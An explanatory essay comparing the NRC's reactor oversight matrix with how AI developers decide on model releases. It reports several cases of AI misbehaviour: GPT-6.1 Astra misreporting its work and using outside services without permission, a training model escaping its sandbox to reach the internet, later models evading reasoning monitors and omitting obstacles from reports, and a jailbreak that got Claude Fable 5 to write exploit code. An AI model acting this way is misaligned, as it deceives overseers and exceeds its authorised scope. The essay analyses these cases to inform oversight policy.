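| 1 | Everything is green | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or two whites in a broad area, such as reactor safety | The operator looks for the causes, and the NRC inspects its work |
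| 3 | One yellow or three whites in a cornerstone, or three whites in a broad area | A wider inspection, including how far the problem extends |
| 4 | One red, several yellows, several degraded cornerstones, or one that stays degraded for too long | Outside review of the operator's safety culture, written commitments, and possibly a shutdown order |
| 5 | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

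Green results cannot cancel a white one. NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* shows the Hope Creek reactor in column 2 rather than column 1 because of a white finding about the systems that respond to accidents. But white results add up, and three in one cornerstone have the same effect as a yellow. The matrix therefore avoids the main weakness of requiring a pass in every domain.

A plant can leave column 4 only after the operator has carried out its written commitments and the NRC has confirmed this, even if the plant's results improve sooner. NRC staff may depart from the matrix, but the agency's top manager has to approve each departure and inform the commissioners.

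Some problems affect every cornerstone, so the NRC tracks them separately. They include poor human performance, failure to find and fix problems, and a workplace where people are afraid to raise concerns. Dishonesty in an AI model is a similar problem, because if a model misreports its work, its other results are harder to trust.

The matrix's results still depend on where the NRC sets the thresholds. An earlier NRC draft counted a cornerstone as degraded after two white findings, whereas the 2021 version requires three. Others wanted to go further and let only yellow or red findings increase oversight. A critic of that idea argued in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) that small findings can be early warnings of larger problems, and cited the Pilgrim plant, which had been in column 4, as a clear example.

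AI developers lack the risk calculations that help the NRC choose a colour, but they could copy the structure of its system. For instance, a developer could mark a domain white when the model has used more than half of its limit there, and require a wider review once three domains are white. The model at 90% of its limit in each of 12 domains would then get 12 whites instead of 12 passes, and so a wider review.

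### OpenAI's route to release

OpenAI's current framework comes closest to requiring a pass in every domain. The company must sufficiently reduce the risks from each capability it rates High or Critical, so a model's weakness in biology can't offset its strength in hacking.

A model goes through three stages, with a safety review before each move. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests it in isolated environments. Next, employees use it for practical work, and may give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Finally, OpenAI offers it to people outside the company.

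Internal use needs its own decision because a model can harm outsiders before it is released. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to an aircraft on a test flight crashing onto people on the ground. Problems can arise even during research. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in network settings to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

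OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. It is unclear how often the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee examines individual models, because OpenAI writes only that they "may" review and oversee the judgements made at each stage. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says that the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. That would be a real veto, but outsiders can't judge how well it works unless OpenAI reports when the committee uses it.

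Outsiders do get a system card for each major release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately instead of giving a single capability score. Later sections cover safeguards and how the model might cause harm.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

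Jain told reporters that the model did better on "laziness" than earlier models and described a trade-off between staying within scope and giving up too easily, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Some invented scores, where higher is better, show what an average could have hidden:

| Behaviour | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its work | 90 | 84 |
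| Staying within authorised scope | 92 | 85 |
| Persistence | 70 | 90 |
| Average | 84 | 86 |

On the average, the new model looks slightly better. With a pass mark of 88 for honesty and for scope, it fails both.

The average is also misleading because it lets persistence offset exceeding scope, when persistence can make exceeding scope worse. A model that gives up at the first barrier does little damage, even if it would have been willing to bypass it. OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox because it kept trying for longer than earlier models.

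Jain's trade-off is still real, because a model that stops at every obstacle never exceeds its scope but is useless. The developer can first reject every version that fails on honesty or scope, then choose among the rest by weighing persistence, speed and cost. Averaging is reasonable in the second step because every remaining version is safe enough to release.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI applied a limit it had set beforehand. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the company's framework has no threshold for honesty. The question is more pressing for the next release. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it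 was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI had also seen both models become easier to jailbreak, and responded by adjusting what they refuse.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The omissions in the new Astra's reports may have been much less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, but without a published limit, outsiders can't see why GPT-6.2 Astra passed and GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

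OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a launch when no public rule forced it to. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection is strong because a company that can refuse a release for unpublished reasons can also approve a release for unpublished reasons.

The refusal applied to only one version of the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would look for the cause of the problems, keep the same base model and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* says the company did not say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

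### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

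The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the jailbreak got only into that margin. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

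The government cited national security as its reason and was particularly concerned about the model's hacking abilities. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that, after the dispute ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In a letter to the company, Lutnick reportedly wrote that it had agreed to find and address security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* treats these commitments as conditions of the model's return.

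The two accounts are compatible. The safeguards had failed to block something they were meant to block, but the failure may have given attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else a skilled attacker could have done with the same technique. The government had to decide quickly, before anyone had thoroughly investigated that question.

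The government's response was much broader than the finding. A problem in cybersecurity cut off people who were using the model to translate letters or plan lessons. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block all cybersecurity work until it had repaired the classifier. In the government's favour, that restriction would have worked only if the classifier could recognise cybersecurity requests, and the classifier had just failed.

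Anthropic eventually made a narrow repair by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its suspension.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun work on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their proposal has four criteria:

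- how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily somebody could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on added ability. But the outline doesn't explain how to combine the four scores, and averaging them would again let a low score offset a severe one. A jailbreak that helps experts attack power grids should not get a moderate rating just because few people know about it, since one online post could make it widely known within an hour.

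### A federal test that the public cannot read

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security in early June that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the testing framework by the beginning of August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential.

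The public therefore knows that the framework is voluntary and that its stated aim is better security, but not what standards a model has to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which models were submitted. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The Financial Times, cited by the Center for AI Safety, had reported that CAISI and the National Security Agency would have a crucial role in setting and monitoring the standards.

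Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary programme was really a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials running it. He wrote this in June, before the framework was finished and in the same month that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. He pointed out that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months and need experience with real users to improve its safeguards. He still thought the government was right to act on the risks.

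Secrecy is useful because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, and an attacker could learn from one. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the standard. Similarly, the NRC withholds details of plants' security weaknesses but publishes the rules for moving a plant from one column to another.

### Restricting one domain instead of the whole model

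A developer doesn't have to choose between full release and none. It can limit the users, the tools or the range of permitted requests, and it can match each limit to a finding:

| Finding | Possible restriction | What ordinary users keep |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerously good at hacking | Only vetted defenders can use it for advanced security work | Everything else |
| Safeguards fail on one kind of biology request | An older model answers those requests | Other biology, and everything else |
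| The model uses outside services without permission | A person approves each connection | Work that needs no outside service |
| The model misreports its own work | None that covers every task | Possibly nothing |

OpenAI restricted the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts it considers risky get stricter refusals. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reserved the most permissive cybersecurity settings for a smaller group with separate approval. Approval in one domain gives a user no extra access in another, so a security company can't use its cybersecurity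 approval to get help with dangerous biology.

The last row of the table helps explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra completely. A developer can add safeguards against hacking, but a model can misreport its work on any task, whether it involves a spreadsheet or a virus, so restricting one kind of task would leave the problem in the others.

Releasing in stages also produces evidence, although less than it seems to. Suppose that 500 trusted organisations each send 200 requests a day for ten days, and nobody finds a serious failure. By the rule of three, the bound on the failure rate is:

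3 ÷ (500 × 200 × 10) = 3 in a million

If the public then sends 100 million requests a day, that bound allows 300 serious failures daily. Trusted organisations are also unlikely to attempt a crime, so their clean record is poor evidence about misuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't use stages.

### What the decision record should keep

If a developer records only "approved", its staff will find it hard to tell later which results were comfortable and which were close. A more useful record keeps the result in each domain, its uncertainty, the previous model's result and any restriction. For an imaginary model, with risk again given as a percentage of the limit, it might look like this:

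| Domain | Result | Plausible range | Previous model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 35 | 20 to 60 | 30 | Release |
| Cybersecurity | 70 with restricted access, 130 without | 50 to 95 with restricted access | 60 | Advanced work for vetted users only |
| Exceeding scope | 85 | 60 to 115 | 65 | A person approves each outside connection |
| Deception | 88 | 70 to 98 | 75 | Release, and test again every month |

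Without restrictions, the model would fail in cybersecurity. For exceeding scope, the central estimate is below the limit of 100, but the range extends above it. The developer therefore can't be confident that the model passes, so it adds a restriction. In deception, the margin has shrunk from 25 points to 12 in one generation. If the score rose by the same amount again, the next model would reach 101, which gives the developer a reason to work on honesty now.

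The record should also include any dissent in the dissenter's own words, with the reply. Suppose one reviewer objected to the deception result because no test lasted longer than an hour, and asked for two more weeks of testing. The head of safety refused, saying that customers would mostly use the model for short tasks. Either of them could be right. If the record includes the disagreement, then after release the developer can count the tasks that run longer than an hour and check the model's reports on those first. The developer can also decide in advance how many false reports would prove the reviewer right, and what it would then switch off.
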